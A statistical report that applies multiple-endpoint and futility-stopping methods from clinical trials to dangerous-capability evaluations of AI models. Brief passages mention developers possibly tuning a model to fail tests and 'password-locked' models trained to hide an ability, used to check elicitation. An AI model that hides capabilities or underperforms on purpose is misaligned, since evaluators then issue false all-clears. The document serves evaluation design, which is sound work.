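# Multiple endpoints and the any-pathway rule in stopping dangerous-capability evaluations

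## Background: hazard tasks, elicitation and stopping a trial early

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid or the making of a pathogen. The evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an independent organisation, give the model tasks related to such harms and record how often it succeeds. If the model has failed many tasks so far, they can keep testing with better tools or more tries, or they can stop and report that the capability is absent. If it has also succeeded a few times, they can instead report that the capability is present. Further testing takes time and money, but stopping with the wrong conclusion means either releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards or burdening a harmless one with safeguards it doesn't need.

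Clinical trials pose a similar decision. A sponsor who measures several outcomes of a drug needs a rule for how many of them must show an effect, and may also want a rule for stopping early once success has become unlikely. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of both kinds of rule. Much of it applies to AI evaluations, but with changes, because an evaluator who stops searching for a capability usually wants to claim that the model lacks it, while a sponsor who gives up on a drug is not trying to show that it has no effect.

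### Tasks, pathways and attempts

A *hazard task* is a test task that evaluators choose because success on it bears on whether an AI system could help cause serious harm. Examples include finding an exploitable flaw in server software and writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Success on such a task is not itself harm, and in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm. In this report, a *pathway* is one complete route to a specified harm, made up of steps that must all succeed. Musheno's biological examples show why the whole route matters. In one study, non-experts' odds of producing a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone.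 But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself.

Evaluators can seldom test the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to argue from these tasks that a model is unable to cause harm. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies by which users or AI systems could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks that are intended to be necessary steps, so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies either. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at them). The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if it exists, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people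 it imitates. Counting failures cannot establish either assumption. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so a report that a dangerous capability is absent covers only the pathways on the red team's list.

*Elicitation* means bringing out the best performance a model can reach, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published example guidelines for it in 2024. METR wants the score to represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of later improvement, because thieves may fine-tune stolen weights, users will try many approaches, and a developer may even have adjusted the model to fail the test. METR also distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. If the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the task instructions, the evaluator should fix the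 problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure counts as real, provided the evaluator has made a good-faith effort to fix such failures on a separate set of practice tasks.

The guidelines also contain a rough stopping rule. Once the spurious failures have been dealt with, the evaluator may stop improving the set-up after addressing every major type of failure, or after addressing the top five causes and finding that new ones keep emerging. METR offered this rule as informed guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation. The rule has no error probability, and calculating one requires counting attempts.

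An *attempt* is one scored run of a model on a task under a stated elicitation method. The same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so the evaluator needs to know its success rate. The *threshold rate* is the lowest success rate per attempt at which a pathway counts as open to the model. It can reasonably be low, because someone who can make 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about attackers and harms that cannot be derived from statistics.

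### A trial with one endpoint

An endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge a treatment in a trial. In *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2024) work through a hypothetical trial with a single endpoint, the time until an event such as death or the progression of a cancer. They measure the effect by the hazard ratio, the rate of events under the new treatment divided by the rate under the control. A ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio below 1 means benefit.

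The *null hypothesis* is the claim that analysts keep unless the data give strong evidence against it. In this trial, it is that the treatment brings no benefit. A *type I error* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means declaring a useless treatment effective. The design caps the probability of this error at 0.025. A *type II error* is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means missing a treatment that works. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is real, and it equals one minus the probability of a type II error. The trial is designed to have 80% power if the true hazard ratio is 0.75. With a single look at the data, this requires 380 events, and the result is significant if the observed hazard ratio is about 0.82 or lower.

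An *interim analysis* is a planned look at the data before the trial ends, with criteria fixed in advance. In the example, the analysts check after 257 events whether they can already declare success. Each extra look adds another chance of a false positive, so they must require stronger evidence at each one, and they raise the maximum slightly to 385 events to preserve the power. They also add a *futility rule* for ending the trial early if it is unlikely to reach its aim. An independent committee is to recommend stopping if the observed hazard ratio is 1 or higher after 129 events, or 0.9 or higher after 257. Some treatments that work will have early results poor enough to meet these criteria, which lowers the power from 80% to 78%. Asikanius and colleagues accept this loss as minimal, though a larger target number of events would restore the power.

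A futility rule also lowers the probability of a type I error, because a trial that has stopped can no longer reject any null hypothesis. A sponsor could use this slack to relax the criterion for success at the end. That makes the futility rule *binding*, because the type I error can exceed the cap of 0.025 if the sponsor continues after the data meet the criterion for stopping. With a *non-binding* rule, the criterion for success is set without regard to futility stops, so the sponsor may override the rule without raising the type I error above the cap. Asikanius and colleagues warn that people confuse the ordinary meaning of "non-binding", that nobody has to stop, with the statistical meaning, that the final criterion has not been relaxed. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, generally recommends non-binding rules because a decision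 to stop is rarely algorithmic and may depend on safety and other data besides the main endpoint.

### Which hypothesis is the null

An evaluation can be read as a trial of this kind, with "capability absent" as the null hypothesis. Success on the hazard tasks would reject the null, and an evaluator who stops after many failures has stopped for futility. Asikanius and colleagues say that after a futility stop no claim is possible about whether the treatment has an effect. The sponsor has only judged that significance is too unlikely to be worth pursuing, and the fault may lie in the trial's design. This does little harm with a drug, which stays off the market unless its benefit is proven, but a model may well be released because nobody has proven it dangerous. An evaluator who stops and reports that the capability is absent has accepted the null hypothesis, and the type I error cap does not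 protect against accepting it wrongly.

Regulators of food and pesticides met the same difficulty and reversed the hypotheses. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* explains that an applicant testing a medicine has to reject the hypothesis of no effect, whereas an applicant testing the safety of a food has to reject the hypothesis that there is an effect. In its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, the European Food Safety Authority bases the analysis of effect studies on the assumption that the product does harm, which the data must then overturn. The guidance notes that, under the usual test, people often mistake a failure to find an effect for a complete lack of one. Likewise, "no significant effect" in the laboratory trial with 153 participants does not show that there was no effect.

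A claim of absence thus takes "capability present" as its null hypothesis. For a single pathway, this means a success rate at or above the threshold rate. The threshold is indispensable here, because no finite number of failures can exclude every rate above zero. An *all-clear* is the verdict that no pathway on the list reaches the threshold. A *false all-clear* is an all-clear given although at least one listed pathway does reach it, and a *false alarm* is a verdict that a capability is present although none does. The names that statisticians would give these two errors depend on the null:

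| | Null: capability absent | Null: capability present |
|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | Type II error | Type I error |
| False alarm | Type I error | Type II error |
| Stopping early after failures | Accepts the null; supports no claim of absence | Rejects the null; needs its own error control |

Which error is called type I matters because trial designers commonly hold type I errors to 2.5% or 5% but tolerate type II errors of 10% or 20%. An evaluator who copied the worked trial, with its 78% power, would accept a 22% chance of missing a capability of the size the test was meant to detect. To avoid the ambiguity, the rest of this report uses only the terms "false all-clear" and "false alarm".

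Reversing the null does not correct for weak elicitation. Senn (1993) described a similar problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is equivalent to an established one. If such a trial finds a difference, we know it was able to detect one, but a finding of equivalence gives no such proof. Likewise, a long run of failures on hazard tasks is to be expected both from an incapable model and from a capable one whose evaluator has poor tools. METR's guidelines offer a partial answer, which is to run the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are known, or on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure brings out the hidden ability, it works at least in that case. Evaluators must still judge whether it works as well on the new model.

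### What a run of failures excludes

Take one pathway and *n* independent attempts, each with the same success rate *p*. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises, so among all rates at or above a threshold *p*₀ it is greatest at *p*₀ itself. Let *e* be the miss probability that the evaluator will tolerate, meaning the chance of seeing nothing but failures on an open pathway. Then *n* straight failures exclude a rate of *p*₀ or more whenever

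(1 − *p*₀)^*n* ≤ *e*, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln *e* / ln(1 − *p*₀).

With *e* = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4 for a threshold rate of 5%, so the evaluator needs 59 attempts. For a threshold rate of 1%, it is 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299.

Doctors know an approximation to this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* exceeds 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/*n*. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. For small *n* the rule gives too high a limit. After ten failures in ten attempts, the limit is 30% by the rule and 26% by the exact formula. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so it never reaches zero. Cook (2010) illustrates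 this with proofreading in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Twenty pages without a typographical error put the rate below 15% of pages, and two hundred put it below 1.5%.

The 5% is the chance of 59 failures if the pathway is just open. It is easily confused with the *residual risk*, the probability that some listed pathway is open despite an all-clear, which depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose for simplicity that the success rate is either exactly 5% or zero. If the evaluator gave the pathway a 10% chance of being open before testing, 59 failures reduce this to about 0.5%. If the evaluator gave it 90%, perhaps because a slightly larger model had already succeeded, about 30% remains. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, by stating prior information openly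 and carrying the full uncertainty forward, because an upper limit chosen for caution can backfire when it is used in a later decision. However, two parties with opposed interests in a release may never agree on a prior, even if they can agree on how many attempts to run.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. An evaluator who planned from the start to allow one success would need 93 attempts to keep the miss probability at 5%. But an evaluator who would have given an all-clear after 59 straight failures, and who extends the test to 93 attempts only because one of the first 59 succeeded, has two chances to clear the pathway. If the pathway's true success rate is 5%, the probability of a false all-clear is then about 7.5%. Asikanius and colleagues describe the same fault in trials where the team postpones the main analysis because an interim one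 fell short of success. An evaluator who keeps testing after 59 straight failures, and withdraws the all-clear at the first success, can only make a false all-clear less likely.

A single success does not prove that a pathway is open either. If the true success rate is 1%, well under a threshold of 5%, an evaluator who reports presence at the first success has about a 45% chance of raising a false alarm within 59 attempts. The bound on the success rate also applies only to the elicitation method used in the attempts. For example, 59 failures with a broken browsing tool exclude a 5% success rate with that tool, but not with a working one.

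### Twenty pathways

Real evaluations cover more than one route to harm. The running example has 20 pathways, each with a threshold rate of 5%. One hazard task represents each complete pathway, so an attempt either gets through the whole route or fails. The evaluator adopts the *any-pathway rule*, which counts the capability as present if at least one pathway is open, so an all-clear requires excluding all 20. Statisticians distinguish union-intersection tests, which declare success if at least one component test succeeds, from intersection-union tests, which require every component to succeed. The evaluator initially plans 59 independent attempts on each pathway and tolerates a 5% miss probability on each.

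## Requiring an effect on at least one endpoint or on all of them

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance for drug companies, describes two rules for deciding whether a trial succeeds. If the trial has *alternative primary endpoints*, an effect on any one of them is enough. For example, a new burn treatment might close wounds faster or leave less scarring, and either benefit alone could justify approving it. A trial with *co-primary endpoints* succeeds only if it shows an effect on all of them. A migraine drug, for instance, must relieve both the pain and whichever other symptom bothers the patient most, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Regulators and sponsors choose between these rules on medical grounds, but the choice determines how strict each test has to be.

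### The two tests

Take a trial with *m* endpoints, and let δᵢ be the drug's true effect on endpoint *i*, with positive values for benefit. Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, state both problems in set notation. If an effect on one endpoint is enough, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no benefit on any of them:

null: ⋂ᵢ {δᵢ ≤ 0}, alternative: ⋃ᵢ {δᵢ > 0}.

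The symbol ⋂ (intersection) means that all the statements hold together, and ⋃ (union) means that at least one of them holds. The *union-intersection test* gets its name because the results that count as success form a union and the null hypothesis is an intersection. Roy (1953) introduced the approach in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* as the "Type I method", which is unrelated to type I errors. He found that it underlies most of the classical tests on normal distributions. For example, the ordinary two-sided t-test rejects a supposed average if the data lie too far above or below it.

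If the drug needs an effect on every endpoint, the two symbols change places:

null: ⋃ᵢ {δᵢ ≤ 0}, alternative: ⋂ᵢ {δᵢ > 0}.

Under the "all" rule, the null hypothesis is that the drug fails on at least one endpoint, and an *intersection-union test* rejects it only if every individual test succeeds. If a drug works on only one of two endpoints, the alternative hypothesis is true under the "at least one" rule, but the null hypothesis is true under the "all" rule. Most of the later dispute over strictness is about such drugs.

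The intersection-union test is older than its name, which Gleser gave it in 1973. Lehmann (1952), in *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses*, mainly studied the null hypothesis that every parameter lies at or below some limit, but he also proved a theorem for the reverse problem. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report he published as an article two years later, worked out the test's general properties. He was thinking of factory goods rather than drugs. A buyer of upholstery fabric wants it to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant, and the industry specification Berger used sets standards for nine such properties. The buyer tests each property and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger considered this procedure very simple but could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

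### Why only "at least one" needs a correction

A *false success* is a verdict that the trial has met its aim although the null hypothesis is true. Let α be the probability of a false success that the regulator tolerates, commonly 2.5% for a claim of benefit. Suppose that the drug has no benefit on any endpoint and that the sponsor tests each one at level α. Under the "at least one" rule, a single mistaken test is enough for a false success, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

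P(at least one test rejects) ≤ P(test 1 rejects) + … + P(test *m* rejects) ≤ *m*α.

The guaranteed limit on the probability of a false success has risen from α to *m*α. In FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, the statistician John Lawrence gives the analogy of a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, which make the chance of rain on at least one day close to 20%. For independent endpoints tested at 2.5% each, the exact probability of a false success is 1 − 0.975^*m*, or about 5% for two endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlated endpoints also inflate the error, though possibly by less.

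Now suppose that the sponsor must show an effect on every endpoint. If the null hypothesis is true, there is at least one endpoint, say endpoint *k*, on which the drug has no benefit. A false success has to pass the test of that endpoint along with all the others, so

P(every test rejects) ≤ P(test *k* rejects) ≤ α.

The proof holds for any number of endpoints and any correlation between them. This made the test attractive for assessing fabric, where some measurements are continuous and others are counts of samples that pass. Berger thought it would be very difficult to build a realistic joint model of all nine measurements, but testing each one separately is easy.

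Berger also showed that the limit of α is usually exact. The probability of a false success comes arbitrarily close to α when the product just fails on one property and is so good on all the others that it is almost certain to pass their tests. If the buyer relaxed one of the tests, some unacceptable fabric would therefore pass with probability greater than α.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of making at least one error of a given kind across a set of tests. In drug trials, the relevant error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. The Bonferroni method keeps this rate at or below α by testing each of the *m* endpoints at level α/*m*, which makes the sum in the first inequality at most α.

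Suppose α is 2.5% and the burn trial's three endpoints have p-values of 0.006 for wound closure, 0.011 for scarring and 0.030 for pain. An endpoint's p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the drug has no effect. The Bonferroni method compares each p-value with 0.025/3, or about 0.0083, so only the effect on wound closure is statistically significant.

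The Holm procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest, relaxing the threshold after each success and stopping at the first failure. The p-value for wound closure again has to be below 0.0083, and it is. Two endpoints remain, so the p-value for scarring only has to be below 0.025/2, or 0.0125, and it is too. The p-value for pain then has to be below 0.025, but it isn't, so the sponsor can claim two effects instead of one.

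To see why this is safe, suppose that *t* of the *m* null hypotheses are true. Before Holm first rejects a true hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, so at least *t* hypotheses remain and the criterion is at most α/*t*. Holm can therefore reject a true hypothesis only if at least one of the *t* true hypotheses has a p-value below α/*t*. By the same inequality as before, this has probability at most *t* × α/*t* = α.

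Holm's first step is identical to Bonferroni's, so the two methods always give the same result on whether the drug has an effect on at least one endpoint. Holm helps only a sponsor who also wants to know which other endpoints show an effect.

Sponsors can also divide α unequally, for example by giving most of it to the endpoint they expect to succeed. If the endpoints are independent, sponsors can use the exact product of probabilities instead of the Bonferroni sum, but the gain is tiny. In an example from Tamhane and Dmitrienko, α is 5% and one of two endpoints receives 4.5%, which leaves 0.50% for the other under Bonferroni and 0.52% under the exact formula. Bonferroni leaves much more of α unused when the endpoints are highly correlated.

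### What each rule costs in power

With several endpoints, power can mean the probability of detecting an effect on at least one of them (*disjunctive power*) or on all of them (*conjunctive power*). Requiring an effect on all endpoints avoids a correction for multiple testing but makes a trial less likely to succeed when the drug works. If two endpoints are uncorrelated and each test has 80% power, the conjunctive power is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. To raise it to 80%, each test needs a power of √0.8, or 89.4%.

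The usual remedy is a larger trial. Raising the power of each test from 80% to 89.4% takes about 31% more participants, by the standard formula for normally distributed outcomes. Correlation between the endpoints reduces this increase slightly, because a trial that succeeds on one is then more likely to succeed on the other. Tamhane and Dmitrienko put the increase at 29% for two endpoints with a correlation of 0.2, and at 58% for four weakly correlated endpoints.

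The next table gives the probability of declaring success under each rule for two uncorrelated endpoints. It assumes that any real effect is large enough for a test at the 2.5% level to detect it with 80% probability.

| Where the drug has an effect | "At least one", each test at 1.25% | "All", each test at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| On neither endpoint | 2.5% (false success) | 0.0625% (false success) |
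| On one endpoint only | 72% | 2.0% (false success) |
| On both endpoints | 92% | 64% |

The "at least one" rule has a weakness too. A test is *unbiased* if, whenever the null hypothesis is false, the test rejects it with probability at least α, the tolerated error rate. Lehmann showed that, under certain regularity conditions, no unbiased test exists for the null hypothesis that every parameter is at or below its limit. For example, in a Bonferroni test with two endpoints and an α of 2.5%, a drug with a tiny benefit on one endpoint and severe harm on the other has barely more than a 1.25% chance of success, even though the null hypothesis is false. This matters little in medicine, where nobody wants to approve such a drug.

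The two rules can lead to different verdicts on the same data. Sponsors of Alzheimer's trials commonly have to show an effect on both cognition and a clinician's overall impression of the patient. In a 24-week study that Tamhane and Dmitrienko analyse, 167 patients took the drug and 161 took a placebo. The test statistics were 2.45 for cognition and 1.65 for the overall impression. The trial failed under the "all" rule, which required both to reach 1.97. It would have succeeded under the "at least one" rule with a Bonferroni correction, which required only one of them to reach 2.25.

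An early trial of tarenflurbil, another Alzheimer's drug, shows why regulators may hesitate to accept a benefit on one outcome alone. In the trial, described in *The prevention and treatment of cognitive decline and dementia*, 210 patients with mild or moderate disease received one of two doses or a placebo for a year. Patients with mild disease on the higher dose declined less in daily activities and global functioning than those on placebo, but their cognition did not differ significantly. In patients with moderate disease, the same dose worsened global functioning. Two doses, two levels of severity and three outcomes give twelve comparisons, so an isolated success among them is weak evidence.

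The larger trial that followed had cognition and daily activities as co-primary endpoints, a planned sample of 1,600 participants, and 96% power. If the 96% applies to each endpoint separately, the conjunctive power was at least 92% however the endpoints were correlated, because the chance of missing at least one of the two effects was at most 4% + 4% = 8%. The trial found no benefit on either endpoint, so it would also have failed under the "at least one" rule.

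### What FDA asks of sponsors

FDA wants sponsors to test each co-primary endpoint at the full level α. Some people had suggested raising each test's level from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 to make up for the lost power. FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it may make it harder to interpret the effect on each feature of the disease that the drug is supposed to improve. FDA instead recommends a larger sample, with about 90% power for each of two independent endpoints. It also advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

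FDA considers it critical to control the overall false-success rate when a trial has alternative primary endpoints. Sponsors may use Bonferroni, Holm or several other procedures, but they must choose the endpoints, the analyses and the procedure before they see the results. FDA does not generally prefer one procedure, but it advises sponsors to pick the most powerful one that suits the trial and still controls the false-success rate. The guidance is not legally binding, and sponsors can propose other approaches.

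A correction is necessary when several tests offer alternative ways to reach the same verdict, so the number of tests alone does not settle whether one is needed. In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, a 2022 submission to FDA, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich give the example of a drug tested in both women and men. An effect in men is neither sufficient nor necessary for approving the drug for women. These are two decisions, so neither the "at least one" rule nor the "all" rule fits. They add that FDA would almost never approve anything if it controlled the familywise error rate across all its decisions.

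### Is the "all" rule too strict?

Niehaus and colleagues also object to FDA's position on co-primary endpoints. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, the probability that both tests succeed at the 2.5% level is only 0.0625%, one-fortieth of the rate FDA tolerates. They point out that testing each endpoint at √0.025, or about 15.8%, would raise the false-success rate to 2.5% and give much more power. They acknowledge that the right level depends on how strongly the tests are correlated.

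But this calculation covers only drugs that have no effect on either endpoint. A drug might instead have no effect on one endpoint and, on the other, an effect that a test at the 2.5% level would detect 80% of the time. At the 15.8% level, it would pass the test of the endpoint it improves about 96% of the time and the other test 15.8% of the time. Its probability of a false success would be about 15%, six times the tolerated rate. To adjust the level safely, one would therefore need to know the drug's true effects as well as the correlation between the tests. Niehaus and colleagues accept that each test should keep its level α if the goal is assurance of an effect on each endpoint. Co-primary endpoints exist to provide this assurance, so I think the objection has little force against them.

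A more careful objection accepts that such drugs are the worst case but doubts that they exist. Tamhane and Dmitrienko call the worst case clinically implausible, because it combines an infinitely large effect on some endpoints with no effect on another, whereas treatments rarely have such different effects. They describe several attempts to gain power from this:

- Hochberg and Mosier (2001) narrowed the null hypothesis to drugs without a benefit on any endpoint.
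- Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007) controlled the average false-success rate over the drugs covered by the null hypothesis, instead of the highest rate.
- Capizzi and Zhang (1996) required one of two endpoints to succeed at the 5% level and the other only at 10% or 20%.

All three proposals give up protection against drugs that work on only some endpoints. Neuhäuser and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that Capizzi and Zhang's rule does not keep the error rate to 5%. A drug with a very strong effect on one endpoint and none on the other would pass the looser version of the rule almost 20% of the time. Hochberg and Mosier's null hypothesis is narrower, and a drug that works on only one endpoint fits neither the null nor the alternative, so a success supports only the claim that the drug has some benefit. An average error rate can be low even if the rate for drugs that work on only some endpoints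 is high, and whether that is acceptable depends on how common such drugs are.

The false-success rate can come close to its maximum of 2.5% without an infinitely large effect on one endpoint. In the table above, the rate is already 2.0% for a drug with an ordinary effect on one endpoint and none on the other. A relaxed rule is therefore reasonable only if there is good evidence that the endpoints improve together, for instance because they measure the same disease process. Without such evidence, testing each endpoint at the full level is safer.

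A test can gain power without exceeding α, but this has a different drawback. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs an intersection-union test for normally distributed data that has the same maximum error rate as the standard likelihood ratio test and more power throughout the alternative. However, Berger had already used a theorem of Lehmann's to show that, under conditions that independent normal endpoints meet, the usual "all" test is the most powerful non-randomised test with a *monotone* criterion for success, meaning that better results on the endpoints can never turn a success into a failure. Under these conditions, a more powerful non-randomised test must break this property, so a sponsor could lose approval because the drug did better, which would be difficult to defend.

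A more transparent way to relax the "all" rule is to change the claim. Tamhane and Dmitrienko describe a procedure that requires the drug to be better than the control on at least one endpoint and no more than a fixed margin worse on any other. It combines a union-intersection test for superiority with an intersection-union test for the margins. The 24-week Alzheimer's study, which failed the "all" rule, meets this requirement with suitable margins. The sponsor may then claim an improvement in cognition without an unacceptable loss in the clinician's overall impression, but not an improvement in both.

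Another complaint about the "at least one" rule is that it loses power. Niehaus and colleagues ask whether sponsors may directly test the hypothesis that all effects are zero, instead of testing each endpoint and correcting for multiplicity. An osteoarthritis trial in Tamhane and Dmitrienko's chapter illustrates the possible gain. The p-values were 0.049 for pain and 0.015 for physical function, so neither meets the Bonferroni criterion of 0.0125, but a test that combines both endpoints gives 0.011, which is significant at the 2.5% level. Such tests work well when a drug has modest benefits on every endpoint, but they can miss a large benefit on only one. Niehaus and colleagues also note that some direct tests, such as the F-test, do not distinguish benefit from harm, so the analyst has to check the direction separately.

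### Denying "at least one" means asserting "none"

The claim that a drug has an effect on at least one endpoint is false only if the drug has an effect on none of them. In set notation, the complement of ⋃ᵢ {δᵢ > 0} is ⋂ᵢ {δᵢ ≤ 0}. An effect on a single endpoint makes the claim true, so showing that it is false requires ruling out an effect on every endpoint. As with a futility stop, failing to prove that there is an effect does not prove that there is none.

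To prove that no endpoint shows an effect, the analyst has to reverse the hypotheses, as in the safety tests of pesticides, and choose the smallest effect *d* that matters. The problem then becomes

null: ⋃ᵢ {δᵢ ≥ *d*}, alternative: ⋂ᵢ {δᵢ < *d*}.

This is an intersection-union problem. Each test can use the full level α, because the analyst can wrongly claim "none" only if a test succeeds on an endpoint where the effect is at least *d*. But the analyst can make the claim only if every test succeeds, so the loss of conjunctive power applies here too.

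Berger's fabric buyer finds a fabric unacceptable if at least one property falls short of its standard, so the buyer can accept it only if every property meets its standard. An evaluator who applies the any-pathway rule to an AI model is in the same position.

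## When a trial with several endpoints may stop for futility

The rule for success also determines when a trial may stop early for futility. Suppose a migraine drug must relieve both pain and nausea, and the interim data show that it will almost certainly not relieve nausea. The trial will then almost certainly fail, however good the results on pain are. If relief of either symptom were enough, the sponsor would have good reason to continue as long as the results on pain looked promising.

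### One hopeless endpoint or all of them

Let *q*ᵢ be the probability, given the interim data, that endpoint *i* will succeed by the end of the trial. Statisticians call it *conditional power* if they calculate it for one assumed size of effect, and *predictive power* if they average over the sizes that the data leave plausible. Call an endpoint hopeless if its *q*ᵢ is below a limit fixed in advance, say 10%. Then

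P(all endpoints succeed) ≤ the smallest *q*ᵢ,

P(at least one endpoint succeeds) ≥ the largest *q*ᵢ.

By the first inequality, one hopeless endpoint makes a trial under the "all" rule hopeless. By the second, one endpoint with a reasonable chance gives a trial under the "at least one" rule a reasonable chance too, so such a trial can be hopeless only if every endpoint is. "And" and "or" therefore change places between success and futility:

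| Rule for success | Declare success if | Stop for futility if |
|---|---|---|
| "All" | every endpoint succeeds (AND) | any endpoint is hopeless (OR) |
| "At least one" | any endpoint succeeds (OR) | every endpoint is hopeless (AND) |

Counting hopeless endpoints is only an approximation, though. If four independent endpoints each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 6%, so a trial under the "all" rule can be hopeless even when none of its endpoints is. If ten independent endpoints each have a 5% chance, every one is hopeless, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. A sponsor that needs only one of many endpoints to succeed could therefore stop too early by judging each one separately. Calculating the probability of success for the whole trial avoids both mistakes, but it requires an assumption about how the endpoints are correlated.

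*BOP2-ENR* (Takeda, Yimer and Kojima, 2026) uses both pairs of operators in a design for early cancer trials. When the endpoints are response to treatment and six months' survival without progression, the treatment is promising if it succeeds on either and futile only if it fails on both. When the endpoints are response and toxicity, the treatment must be both effective and safe, so it is futile if it fails on either.

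Takeda and colleagues call response and progression-free survival "co-primary", a term they took from an earlier design. They point out that regulators reserve it for endpoints that must all succeed. *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline*, a paper on international trials, uses the term as regulators do and gives "dual primary" endpoints as an example of those where success on one is enough. A reader who assumes the regulatory meaning of "co-primary" in *BOP2-ENR* will get its futility rule backwards.

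### How often each rule stops a trial

Take two independent endpoints and one interim analysis after half the data. The analysts treat an endpoint as hopeless if its one-sided p-value exceeds 0.5, which means that the observed effect points in the wrong direction. As in the earlier table of success rates, assume that any real effect is large enough for a test at the 2.5% level to detect it with 80% probability on the full data. An endpoint without an effect then looks hopeless half the time, and an endpoint with an effect looks hopeless 2.4% of the time. These are the probabilities that the trial stops:

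| Where the drug has an effect | "All": stop if either endpoint looks hopeless | "At least one": stop if both look hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| On neither endpoint | 75% (correct) | 25% (correct) |
| On one endpoint only | 51% (correct) | 1.2% (wrongful) |
| On both endpoints | 4.7% (wrongful) | 0.06% (wrongful) |

The "at least one" rule needs a correction for multiple testing when claiming success, but not when stopping for futility. The reverse is true of the "all" rule. Let γ be the largest probability that an endpoint with a real effect looks hopeless. Under the "all" rule, if *m* endpoints have real effects, any one of them can stop the trial by chance, so the probability of a wrongful stop is only guaranteed to be at most *m*γ. Under the "at least one" rule, a wrongful stop requires an endpoint with a real effect to look hopeless along with all the others. The probability of this is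 at most γ, for any number of endpoints and any correlation between them.

But the "at least one" rule also stops far fewer trials of useless drugs. With ten independent endpoints, a drug that does nothing looks hopeless on all of them in only 0.1% of trials, whereas the "all" rule would stop 99.9% of such trials. Positive correlation between the endpoints helps because bad results then tend to coincide. Otherwise the sponsor has to set a higher bar for each endpoint at the interim analysis or add more interim analyses.

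### Choosing the boundaries in a kidney trial

A common but arbitrary rule is to stop for futility if the p-value exceeds 0.5. A stricter cutoff, such as 0.2, can greatly reduce power, while a lenient one, such as 0.8, lets most ineffective treatments continue. In *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints*, Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017) therefore set limits on the loss of power and the probability of a wrongful stop, then chose the pair of boundaries within those limits that most often led to a correct stop.

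Schüler and colleagues tried the method on simulated versions of RENAAL, a placebo-controlled trial of losartan in patients with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. RENAAL's primary endpoint was the time to the first of three events: a doubling of serum creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. Schüler and colleagues added death alone as another endpoint. They assumed hazard ratios of 1.39 for the primary endpoint and 1.35 for death. They divided the control group's rate by the treated group's, so a ratio above 1 means benefit. They counted a stop as wrongful if these assumptions held and as correct if the true ratio for death was 1.2 or lower. They chose the 1.2 threshold for illustration and would leave it to clinical experts in practice.

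The simulated trials had one interim analysis, at half the planned information, and 90% power before any futility rule. Schüler and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points of power and wrongful stops in up to 2.5% of trials. They compared three requirements for success, and in each case a poor result on either endpoint could stop the trial:

| Success requires | Participants | Best boundaries (composite, death) | Correct stops with these | Correct stops at 0.5 | Wrongful stops at 0.5 |
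|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit on both endpoints | 1,260 | 0.43, 0.44 | 11.7% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Benefit on the composite, death not unacceptably worse | 820 | 0.65, 0.37 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Benefit on the composite only | 730 | 0.69, 0.65 | 8.5% | 15.8% | 6.0% |

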